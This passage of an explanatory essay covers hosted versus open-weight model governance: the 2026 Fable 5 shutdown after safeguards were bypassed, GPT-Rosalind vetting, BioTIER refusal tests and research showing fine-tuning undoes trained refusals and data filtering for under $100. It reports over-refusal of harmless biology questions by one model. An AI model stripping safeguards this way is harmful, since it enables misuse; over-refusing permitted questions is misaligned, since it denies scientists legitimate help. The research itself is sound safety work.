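
OpenAI can at least set an end date for fine-tuned models, since it keeps them all on its own servers. Thinking Machines Lab gives up that power when it lets Tinker customers download theirs. The company's *Manage Checkpoints* describes a function for exporting weights "for use outside Tinker". (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights or adapter at some point in training.) Customers keep the downloaded files after the download links expire. They can run the adapter alongside its base model or merge the two into a single model that runs without Tinker, and they can upload either one to Hugging Face.

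Thinking Machines has considerable power over a checkpoint while it is still on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to monitor how customers use the service, suspend access immediately if it sees a security risk or a breach of its rules, and remove stored content. When an account closes, the customer normally gets 30 days to download its files. A customer whose account was closed for breaking the rules does not get this period and could lose everything left on the server.

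A customer who had already downloaded a copy would keep it, and no filter, repair or suspension would affect it. The customer also controls other people's access. Thinking Machines Lab's *tinker checkpoint* gives commands for sharing a checkpoint with other users and for making it private again, and only the owner of the training run can use them. Making a checkpoint private does not delete copies others have already downloaded.

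Removing a base model from the service would achieve little, because its weights are already public. Thinking Machines Lab's *What’s new* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the largest model on Tinker and the strongest open-weight model on several tests of coding and office work.

Once a model's weights have been released, the developer's remaining control is a contract. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the company's downloadable models and any modified versions, prohibits uses such as weapons development and cyberattacks. It also prohibits bypassing or removing built-in safeguards for prohibited purposes. The policy may influence a business that has a reputation to protect and can be sued. To enforce it against someone working in private, the company would have to discover what that person had done and identify them. Even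 a successful lawsuit would not remove every copy of the model.

### How long a flaw stays open

Suppose a provider launches a model on day 0, and a customer fine-tunes it on day 20. On day 30, a researcher finds a flaw that lets people get harmful answers. The provider adds a filter to only the original model on day 37, and retires both versions on day 400.

| Version | When the flaw closes | Days open after discovery |
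|---|---|---|
| Hosted original | Day 37 | 7 |
| Hosted fine-tuned version, without the filter | Day 400 | 370 |
| Hosted fine-tuned version, if the provider extends the filter to it on day 60 | Day 60 | 30 |
| Downloaded weights | No fixed end | Unlimited |

The fine-tuned version stays vulnerable more than 50 times as long as the original, even though both run on the provider's servers. Hosting made a quick fix possible, but the provider did not apply it to every version. Extending the filter to the fine-tuned version on day 60 would cut its 370 days of exposure to 30. A provider that wants credit for its ability to patch should therefore be able to show which fine-tuned versions each patch covers.

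These figures understate the risk from the hosted model in two ways. Someone may have found the flaw before the researcher did and used it from the first day. The filter will also miss some attempts. If people try the technique 1,000 times a day and it always works, 7,000 attempts succeed between days 30 and 37. If the filter then stops 99% of attempts, ten a day still get through, or another 3,630 by day 400. Many people would give up once the technique became unreliable, although others would look for a new one. A filter greatly reduces the harm from a flaw, but it rarely stops misuse as completely as the table suggests. The example also assumes that nobody has stolen the hosted weights.

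A flaw in a model's refusals hardly matters to a determined attacker who has downloaded the weights, because the attacker can fine-tune the refusals away instead. The developer also can't correct a downloaded copy unless its owner installs the fix.

A developer that is unsure about a model can host it for six months, watch what people manage to do with it, and then publish the weights if nothing alarming has happened. If it publishes first and discovers a serious problem six months later, returning to hosting won't solve it, because copies of the weights will still exist. The case for waiting is stronger when the possible harm is greater and when the developer expects to learn more in those months.

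Waiting to release weights has a drawback, however, because the company hosting a model can change the terms of use or end access. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only open weights can make an AI truly the user's property, while acknowledging that they remove any possibility of gatekeeping. Once the weights are released, the developer cannot take the model back, whether it is dangerous or useful.

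### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

In June 2026 users suddenly lost access to two hosted Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

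Three days later the US government used export controls, laws restricting the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown shortly after midnight, about seven hours after the order.

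The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Whether this justified a shutdown is debatable. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers, since the order did not affect those other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had little to weigh against the company's account.

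Some people saw the order as part of a wider political quarrel. The administration had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told his followers that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others, including Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

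On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

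The shutdown showed that a developer can switch off a hosted model, a power it gives up when it publishes the weights. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 as an open-weight model on 9 June, people around the world would probably have had copies by 12 June, and Anthropic could not have switched those off even if ordered to. If the reported flaw had been as serious as officials feared, a response within hours could have prevented a great deal of harm.

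But the shutdown also took the model away from all its legitimate users. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw, but said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck says that security leaders around the world are now wary of relying on hosted models that can vanish from the market. Bove describes a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, because the government could switch off its models again.

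Suppose the poison-control firm had built its assistant on a hosted model that went offline. The centres would have lost the assistant in the middle of a shift, and the firm could not have moved its adapter to another company's model. With downloaded weights, the assistant would have kept working, but the firm would have had to find and fix any safety problems itself. A sensible firm might use the hosted model and keep a tested open-weight model in reserve, though it would have to pay for and maintain both.

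The order behind the June shutdown covered only foreign nationals, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not tell which customers those were. Better customer information would have made the shutdown narrower, since a provider that knows who its customers are can withdraw a model from only some of them.

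## Identity checks and tiered access

Know-your-customer checks establish who a customer is, and sometimes why they want access, before a company serves them. Banks have long used these checks to combat money laundering, and some AI companies now use them for models that could help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks. They matter especially for hosted fine-tuning, where a customer's training may have removed the model's refusals.

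### What the checks can establish

A government ID shows that an applicant is a real person with a particular name. Company records or a university email address can connect that person to an institution. The provider can then compare the applicant's description of the planned work with what the institution normally does. If a software company with no laboratory asks for help with virology, a reviewer has good reason to ask more questions.

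None of this shows what the applicant intends. A pharmacist with a clean record could pass every check and still be planning to poison someone. What the provider learned from an application also gradually goes out of date after approval, as projects change, employees leave and people share passwords.

Identity checks make bans more effective. Banning a customer at the first alarm achieves little if the same person can open another account under a different name. Requiring a separate verified identity for each account makes that harder. It also gives investigators a name to start with, although the name may be stolen.

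### How an organisation gets GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for biology and drug research, only through trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first model on 16 April for qualified business customers in the United States. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

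OpenAI then gradually let more groups apply. In late May, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced sponsored access for vetted developers working on defences against disease outbreaks, and access for selected US government and allied partners. Eligible organisations worldwide could apply from 3 June, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, though the model remained a research preview until 11 September. On 15 October, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible university laboratories.

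OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview, sets three conditions. First, the organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. Second, it must have procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. Third, it must give access only to people with an approved need and remove it promptly when that need ends. The last two conditions concern how well the organisation is run, which a reviewer can examine more easily than anyone's intentions.

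The process, set out in the form and in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a guide for customers, has five main steps:

1. Someone with authority to represent the organisation applies. This person goes through a government ID check, supplies basic business information, describes the research and intended use, and certifies that the answers are accurate.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which of two levels the organisation qualifies for. Discovery covers everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research covers "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organisations can use. Moving from Discovery to Research takes another review.
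3. A verified owner or administrator of the organisation's account accepts the terms and prices and authorises activation.
4. The organisation decides which of its staff may use the model. OpenAI tells its largest customers to leave the model off by default and switch it on for approved users only.
5. Staff begin work, with stricter monitoring at the Discovery level than at the Research level.

The last step means that OpenAI watches the organisations it trusts most, which have its most capable biology model, less closely than the others. This is reasonable if the extra review is good at identifying responsible laboratories, since close monitoring is intrusive and can interrupt legitimate work. But a mistaken approval at the Research level is more dangerous, and OpenAI is less likely to notice it.

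The ID check in the application form also covers only the person who submits the form. An administrator can add colleagues by entering their email addresses or uploading a list, so OpenAI relies on the organisation to know who they are. If the June order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models had applied to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI would probably have had to ask each customer about its staff to avoid shutting off access for everyone.

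Revoking access also depends heavily on the customer, which has to remove people who leave or change jobs. This is easy to get wrong because a user can belong to several groups, and one group can still grant access after an administrator has switched it off in another. OpenAI can also withdraw access itself, since it hosts the model. To judge how well this works, outsiders would need to know how many applicants OpenAI has rejected and how many approved customers it has later suspended. Its launch announcement and customer guide give neither figure.

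### What approval does not unlock

Approved customers still face restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access alongside the model's behaviour, safeguards in the surrounding system, and further protections against biological and chemical misuse. Discovery and Research each have separate biological safeguards. Outside biology, the previous model received the same safety training as the general-purpose GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). Approving a biologist for access should therefore not make the model more willing to help with a cyberattack.

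Customers may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work by authorised staff. They may not share login details or offer the model to outsiders through a product or service. These rules prevent an approved company from reselling access to people OpenAI has never vetted, but they also rule out some good uses. For example, the poison-control firm from earlier could not build its assistant on GPT-Rosalind, because the people using it would work for the firm's customers. Each poison centre would have to qualify separately, and a centre that mainly answers emergency calls might not count as a research organisation.

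OpenAI's tests suggest that the June version was only modestly better at research than the public GPT-5.5. It scored 27.5% against 25.1% on medicinal chemistry, 21.6% against 20.4% on long genomics analyses, and 63.2% against 55.8% on help with laboratory procedures. The tests measured useful scientific work, not the ability to cause harm. They also don't show how often either model would refuse a sensitive question, which may matter more to a virologist than a few points on a test. Still, vetting can only prevent harm that people could not do with the public model, and the difference in ability on these tests was fairly small.

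### A restricted model for cybersecurity

OpenAI runs a similar programme for security work. TrustList's product listing *GPT-6-Cyber* describes a model that OpenAI released on 5 November for investigating software vulnerabilities, reproducing them in authorised test environments and checking fixes. Customers must qualify for Daybreak Red, OpenAI's highest level of cybersecurity access, and then get separate approval for this model.

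Daybreak Red organisations must use single sign-on, which lets a company control employees' access through one central login, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. These requirements make it harder to use a stolen password and easier to cut off a former employee's access. The GPT-Rosalind application form asked more generally for enterprise-grade security.

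The extra caution fits the model's abilities. OpenAI reported that the model scored 48.5% on a test of whether it can exploit a given flaw in a remote computer, up from 32.1% for the previous cyber model. OpenAI also raised its rating of the model's cybersecurity risk from "High" to "Critical".

Customers may find it somewhat easier to prove a legitimate purpose in security than in biology, because a company can show that it owns a computer system or has permission to test it. Biologists have no equally simple way to prove that an experiment is defensive. But a customer with permission to test one system could use the results against another that runs the same software, so the provider still has to trust the customer after approval.

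### Which questions need a verified scientist?

A provider also has to decide which information to reserve for vetted users. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, proposed a division for biology. Their team at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had 15 specialists write 542 questions and sorted them into three groups by risk:

| Group | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
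| Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | No one, except specially vetted researchers testing whether safeguards work |
| Research with both valuable and harmful uses | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Harmless or widely known biology | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues would also remove the material in the top group from training data. They marked questions about pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, so that a provider could keep those questions restricted even for verified scientists.

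A test of 52 models on questions grouped by risk shows why verification is attractive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the two riskier groups, more than any other model, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of its mistaken refusals were on subjects close to the boundary between harmless and risky. A model that has no information about its user has to give a virologist and a stranger the same answer, so enough caution for the stranger will often frustrate the virologist. With reliable verification, a provider could be strict with the public and more helpful to scientists.

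The same results show that vetting achieves little when the public models are permissive. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, refused 67.2% of the riskier questions in May but only 52.3% when Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on 2 July. Anyone with ordinary access could therefore get answers to nearly half of them while OpenAI was carefully vetting applicants for GPT-Rosalind. The test recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct or would help anyone do harm. The newer GPT-6 models may also behave differently. But a 15-point change within weeks means that the protection an access programme provides can change even when the programme stays the same.

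### Four ways vetting can fail

Marshall and colleagues identify several obstacles to giving scientists special access: credential sharing, uneven institutional oversight, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent. They note that other fields already verify users through their institutions, as when governments vet laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI and biosecurity.

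Credential sharing becomes more likely to cause trouble as a programme grows. In an invented example, 50 organisations each have 100 approved users, and each user has a one in 2,000 chance per year of sharing or losing a login. The chance of at least one such incident in a year is then 92%. Most would be harmless, such as a scientist lending an account to a colleague whose approval is late. Multi-factor authentication stops many thieves who have only a password, but it does little about an approved user who willingly logs in for someone else. To catch that, the provider has to notice a change in how the account is used.

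Institutions also vary in how well they supervise their staff. A large drug company may have a compliance department and security specialists who review unusual activity, while a small laboratory may rely on its director to notice problems. OpenAI requires a named person accountable for safety, which gives it someone to call, but that person may have no time or training for the job. OpenAI also warns that one laboratory's approval does not cover people in other departments just because they have a university email address. This is sensible, because a university can have excellent oversight in its medical school and very little elsewhere.

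Spoofing means pretending to be a legitimate user, for instance with a forged document or an email address from a real institution. Asking for several kinds of evidence makes this harder, since a forger would need an ID, a plausible organisation and a believable research programme that all fit together. A well-funded group could still pass the checks by setting up a genuine company and doing some genuine research, but having to spend months on this and leave records is a real deterrent.

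Intent is the hardest of the four to check, because better documents don't establish it. A provider can monitor for later requests that don't fit the approved purpose, and a record of that purpose makes the monitoring much more useful. But a malicious expert could choose a cover story close to the harmful project, and honest scientists often change direction after an unexpected result. Good vetting also leaves few malicious customers, so most alarms about approved users would be false.

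### Where fine-tuning fits into a tiered system

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in September 2026, proposes tiers for AI models in general. It would tie access to a model's capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field of use, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. Each of the four gets a score from 1 to 3, and the model's tier is the highest score:

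T = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

A single high score is therefore enough to put a model in the top tier. The proposal gives no detailed rules for fine-tuning and states only that modification "depends on tier". But its rules on access and downloads imply roughly the following:

| Tier | Who gets access | What this implies for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them |
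| 2. Exploration | Registered users, with stricter identity checks as capability rises | Some models are downloadable under a licence; for others, verified users could fine-tune on the provider's servers |
| 3. Frontier | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose | Only on the provider's servers, with full records of use, if at all |

The choice between hosting and downloading matters most in Tier 2. The proposal would allow "gated downloads", which are available only to people who identify themselves. A gated download uses the identity check only once, while a provider of hosted fine-tuning can keep using it to connect later training data and requests to a known customer.

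A customer's fine-tuning could also move a model into a higher tier. For example, a general model that scores 2 for capability and 1 for everything else belongs in Tier 2. If a customer fine-tunes it for biological design, one of the high-consequence fields that the proposal names, its score for consequences could rise to 3. The new version would then belong in Tier 3, but the customer would have passed only the Tier 2 checks. A host could spot the change from the training data and require further approval before making the new version available, but no one could do this after a gated download.

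Under the proposal's safety score, a model should get the narrowest access within its tier, or move provisionally to the next tier, if people have shown that its safeguards can be removed. Researchers have removed safeguards from both hosted and downloadable models, so the rule, read strictly, could push most capable models towards Tier 3, at least for customers who want to fine-tune them. That would conflict with the proposal's aim of keeping Tier 2 broad.

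One way around this is to treat fine-tuning as a separate permission. Many verified customers could use a Tier 2 model in its original form, and fewer could retrain it. The permission would also have to cover who uses the retrained model, because one approved employee could train a version without refusals and make it available to hundreds of colleagues. OpenAI's guide to GPT-Rosalind describes access through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API (which lets customers' own software send requests), and does not mention fine-tuning. If customers cannot retrain the model, OpenAI can rely on the biological safeguards as well as its vetting.

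### Who loses out and who decides

Vetting requires honest applicants to give up some privacy. Applicants for GPT-Rosalind must show ID and describe their research, which may be an unpublished idea or a trade secret. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data, but approval for GPT-Rosalind does not automatically add privacy protections or stop OpenAI from retaining data. Laboratories on the academic plan do not automatically get OpenAI's business-level privacy arrangements either. A provider that monitors for misuse can hardly avoid retaining some data, because it cannot investigate a pattern of misuse if it deletes every request immediately.

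The requirements also favour established institutions. An independent researcher has no misconduct office, and a small start-up is unlikely to have a programme against insider threats. Both may be trustworthy but lack evidence to show a reviewer. The sponsored plan for academic laboratories is available only at US universities and does not include the API. A university laboratory in Kenya would have to apply through the ordinary business route or, if its work qualified, the biodefence programme.

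Sponsored access solves part of this problem by removing the price. OpenAI also offers a workspace that it manages to qualified organisations without a large business account. Neither gives a small group the oversight it lacks, but a university or non-profit could do so by vouching for independent researchers and supervising their use, much as some institutions already give visiting scientists access to their laboratories. The host would need money and staff, and would probably want some protection from blame if a researcher deceived it.

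A harder objection is that OpenAI decides what counts as legitimate science. It has a commercial interest in approving large customers and avoiding controversial ones. It also warns rejected applicants in its guide that resubmitting does not guarantee approval. Even a fair reviewer might know too little about an unusual field to recognise good work in it.

Government vetting has its own problems. In June 2026 OpenAI initially limited a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of partners approved by the Trump administration. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials may have intelligence that a company lacks, which helps them decide whom to trust, but they can also reward political allies or act on weak evidence.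 Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, told O'Brien that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

*MAIAM* recommends that independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, define the tiers and govern access. An international standards body would publish common criteria and the evidence that each tier requires. This would reduce the conflict of interest, and a laboratory might need to prove its credentials only once instead of to every AI company. But a mistake in a shared system would affect every participating company, so a wrongly rejected scientist could lose access to all of their models at once. An outside body should therefore hear appeals and publish how often it overturns decisions.

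Rejected applicants can turn to open-weight models instead. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, the most cautious open-weight model refused 47.1% of the riskier questions, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398. Anyone can download such a model without showing ID, so restricting it depends on safeguards that remain in the weights.

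## Safeguards built into downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up screening, patching and identity checks, so any protection must be in the weights at release and survive whatever training people do afterwards. Tamper resistance is how much data, computing and skill it takes to undo a safeguard. With enough tamper resistance, a developer could publish even a very capable model without needing a host to keep it safe.

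Developers have tried training refusals to survive later fine-tuning, removing dangerous knowledge from a model that has already learned it, and filtering the training data so that the model never learns it. Missing knowledge ought to be harder to get around than trained refusals, because the attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model rather than just make the model willing to answer.

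### Refusals that are meant to survive fine-tuning

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, May 2026) surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and tested six of them. An attacker needs a model that is capable and complies with harmful requests, and each defence is meant to prevent one or the other. "Anchoring" defences are meant to stop the model from learning to give harmful answers. "Self-destruction" defences let the model learn them but are meant to ruin its general ability as it does. One of these, CTRAP, simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with an error code.

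In simplified form, many anchoring defences search for weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

max L(θ + δ), over all changes δ in the set Δ

Here L is high when the model answers harmful requests or does badly on ordinary ones, and δ is a small change to the weights or to the model's internal activity. The developer trains the model to stay safe under the worst change in Δ. Other defences, including the first stage of Antibody, simulate a short attack and minimise

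L(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, R is a penalty for how well the attack worked, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Neither formula covers changes outside Δ or attacks longer than the simulated one. Suppose Δ includes changes up to size 1, and each step of fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction. The attacker reaches that limit after 100 steps, and step 101 takes no more compute than step 100. The developer could prepare for larger changes, but the attacker decides how long to train, and does so after the developer has finished.

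Zloczower and colleagues tested this by training for longer. They applied each of the six defences to four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights each, then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. They repeated this at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs with a defence and 12 without. A judge model scored the answers to 1,000 other harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for usefulness, and 600 ordinary test questions measured general ability.

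In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528, so after three passes the defences had made almost no difference. Results elsewhere varied more, as these four runs at the highest learning rate illustrate:

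| Model and defence | Harmfulness | General ability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine failed on Llama-2, since the attacker ended up with a model that was both more harmful and more capable. On Qwen3, VAA at least left the attacker with a model of little ability. It scored 0.255, which is close to guessing because most of the ability questions have four options. The only clear success was VAA on Zephyr, which held at all three learning rates. But that model scored only 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so honest users would have had a much less capable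 model. An attacker could also download a different model instead.

Even a small rise in harmfulness meets the standard of "more harmful than at release", and the smallest was only 0.022. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once, with one set of harmful data, so individual figures could change with another run or dataset. Their attack was simple, did not target the weaknesses of any particular defence, and was limited to three passes. They can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. Earlier work they cite found that changing the random seed or the training schedule was enough to overturn the original conclusions about two other defences, RepNoise and TAR.

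A host can cap the length of each fine-tuning job, but someone who downloads the weights has no such limit, and few attackers would be able to run 100 training steps but not 1,000.

### Removing knowledge after training

If refusals can be removed this easily, a developer might prefer to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Methods for doing this to a finished model are called "unlearning". SAM-unlearning, one of the six defences in the May test, was originally a method for removing knowledge of hazardous biology, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to harmful requests in general. In its runs, too, the models were more harmful at the end than at the start.

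*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method called circuit breaking, which trains adapters that preserve the model's internal activity on harmless text but redirect it on hazardous text, so that the model can no longer process that text coherently. This worked well against ordinary questions, but fine-tuning the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous material, quickly restored the knowledge.

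The likely explanation is that circuit breaking makes knowledge hard to reach but leaves much of it in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often fewer, had consistently undone existing tamper-resistance methods. They therefore tried to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge at all.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered the training data

A language model's training data contains hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read. O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two stages:

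1. A program searches every document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents. It estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted kind of knowledge, and the program removes those above a threshold.

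The first stage, a word search, takes little computing but flags many harmless documents, because words such as "pathogen" also appear in harmless writing. The second stage, a classifier, restores many of those documents. Since the classifier reads only a small share of the data, it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the documents.

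The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the full set. They tested the models with public questions about biology that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Many of the answers were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that models could answer without seeing the question itself, and also used a format that hid the alternative answers. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

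In the main test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not restore the missing knowledge, presumably because the filtered models had never learned it.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. They point out that people who can find such passages can also read them without a model's help. That limits the damage, although a model may still be able to explain a passage that a novice would not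 understand.

A host could use the same weakness to its advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter its model's training data, then connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted users only. A virologist could get full answers, while public users could extract little of that knowledge even if the model's refusals failed.

The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology, rather than just leaving them ignorant. This made little difference to tamper resistance and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess better. The result suggests that more aggressive treatment of the data is not always safer.

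### Ten thousand steps for under $100

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (October 2026) estimate the cost of the retraining in *Deep Ignorance*. The four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two H200s, a type of specialised AI chip. A single full run would need close to ten chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

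Both findings can be true, because filtering resisted much more training than any rival method, but that much training is still cheap for a model of this size. Even if the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, the same run on a model a hundred times larger would cost about $5,000, which would deter a casual user but not a funded group.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues had their 300 million tokens ready, while an attacker might have to find, clean and assess the material. If the filter removes knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, preparing the data could take far more time and money than the computing. If the knowledge is in public journals, filtering mostly adds some work for the attacker.

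### What filtering did to protein models

Maiwald and colleagues' paper is mainly about protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models in research, and developers usually publish the weights. Some developers already leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution, but nobody had measured how well this keeps working as models get larger.

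Maiwald and colleagues trained models with the widely used ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all available proteins and others with various groups of viral proteins filtered out. The widest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives. They then tested how well the models could fill in hidden amino acids, predict how mutations affect a protein, and predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

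Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks on viral proteins, but not at every size in every task. All the models became worse at filling in hidden amino acids, while the loss in predicting mutations was statistically clear only at 650 million weights and above. Performance on other proteins stayed roughly the same or, in one task, rose slightly.

The effect of filtering grew with model size because viral data improved large models more. The researchers scored mutation predictions by how well a model's ranking correlated with laboratory results. For viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest when the training data was complete, but only 0.071 higher when viral proteins were missing. For non-viral proteins, the gain was 0.23 either way. The filtered models therefore kept almost all the benefit of larger size for harmless work but only about a third of it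 for viruses, which is what a developer would want from a filter.

But fine-tuning on the removed proteins almost entirely restored the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues give the cost in computing operations and convert the highest figures to $47–79. The same conversion gives these approximate costs for full recovery:

| Number of weights | Filling in hidden amino acids | Predicting the effects of mutations |
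|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery rose steeply with model size. Larger models learned faster from each step, but this didn't make up for how much more they had to recover. Maiwald and colleagues think the fine-tuning required could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That is plausible, but it extends the trend well beyond the sizes they tested, and they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. The recovered models also became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, though by much less than they improved on viral ones.

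These costs exclude the work of finding the data, but that work matters less here than for chatbots because most of the relevant protein data is public. The tests also measured scientific ability, and nobody yet has a way to translate a change in those scores into a risk of harm. The models needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family, and did not easily make up for missing data with data from other families, so controlling access to new and dangerous data could help preserve the effect of a filter.

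### Evo 2 and the falling need for skill

Two groups had already tested the same kind of safeguard on Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus).

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that retraining restored some of the missing predictive ability. On a virus absent from its training data, the retrained model scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while a specialist tool scored 0.8. Retraining also improved the model's predictions of viral sequences that the researchers had held back from training, but its advantage on these sequences over a control version, retrained on viruses that infect only bacteria, was not statistically significant.

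Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery of the filtered capability depended on how closely the viruses in the retraining data were related to those in the test. Recovery took less than one hour on a single chip for close relatives. It was much harder across more distant groups, and in one case 2,000 retraining steps produced no significant improvement. They also found that the filtered model's internal activity already contained some relevant information before retraining, so filtering had removed less than the model's poor answers suggested.

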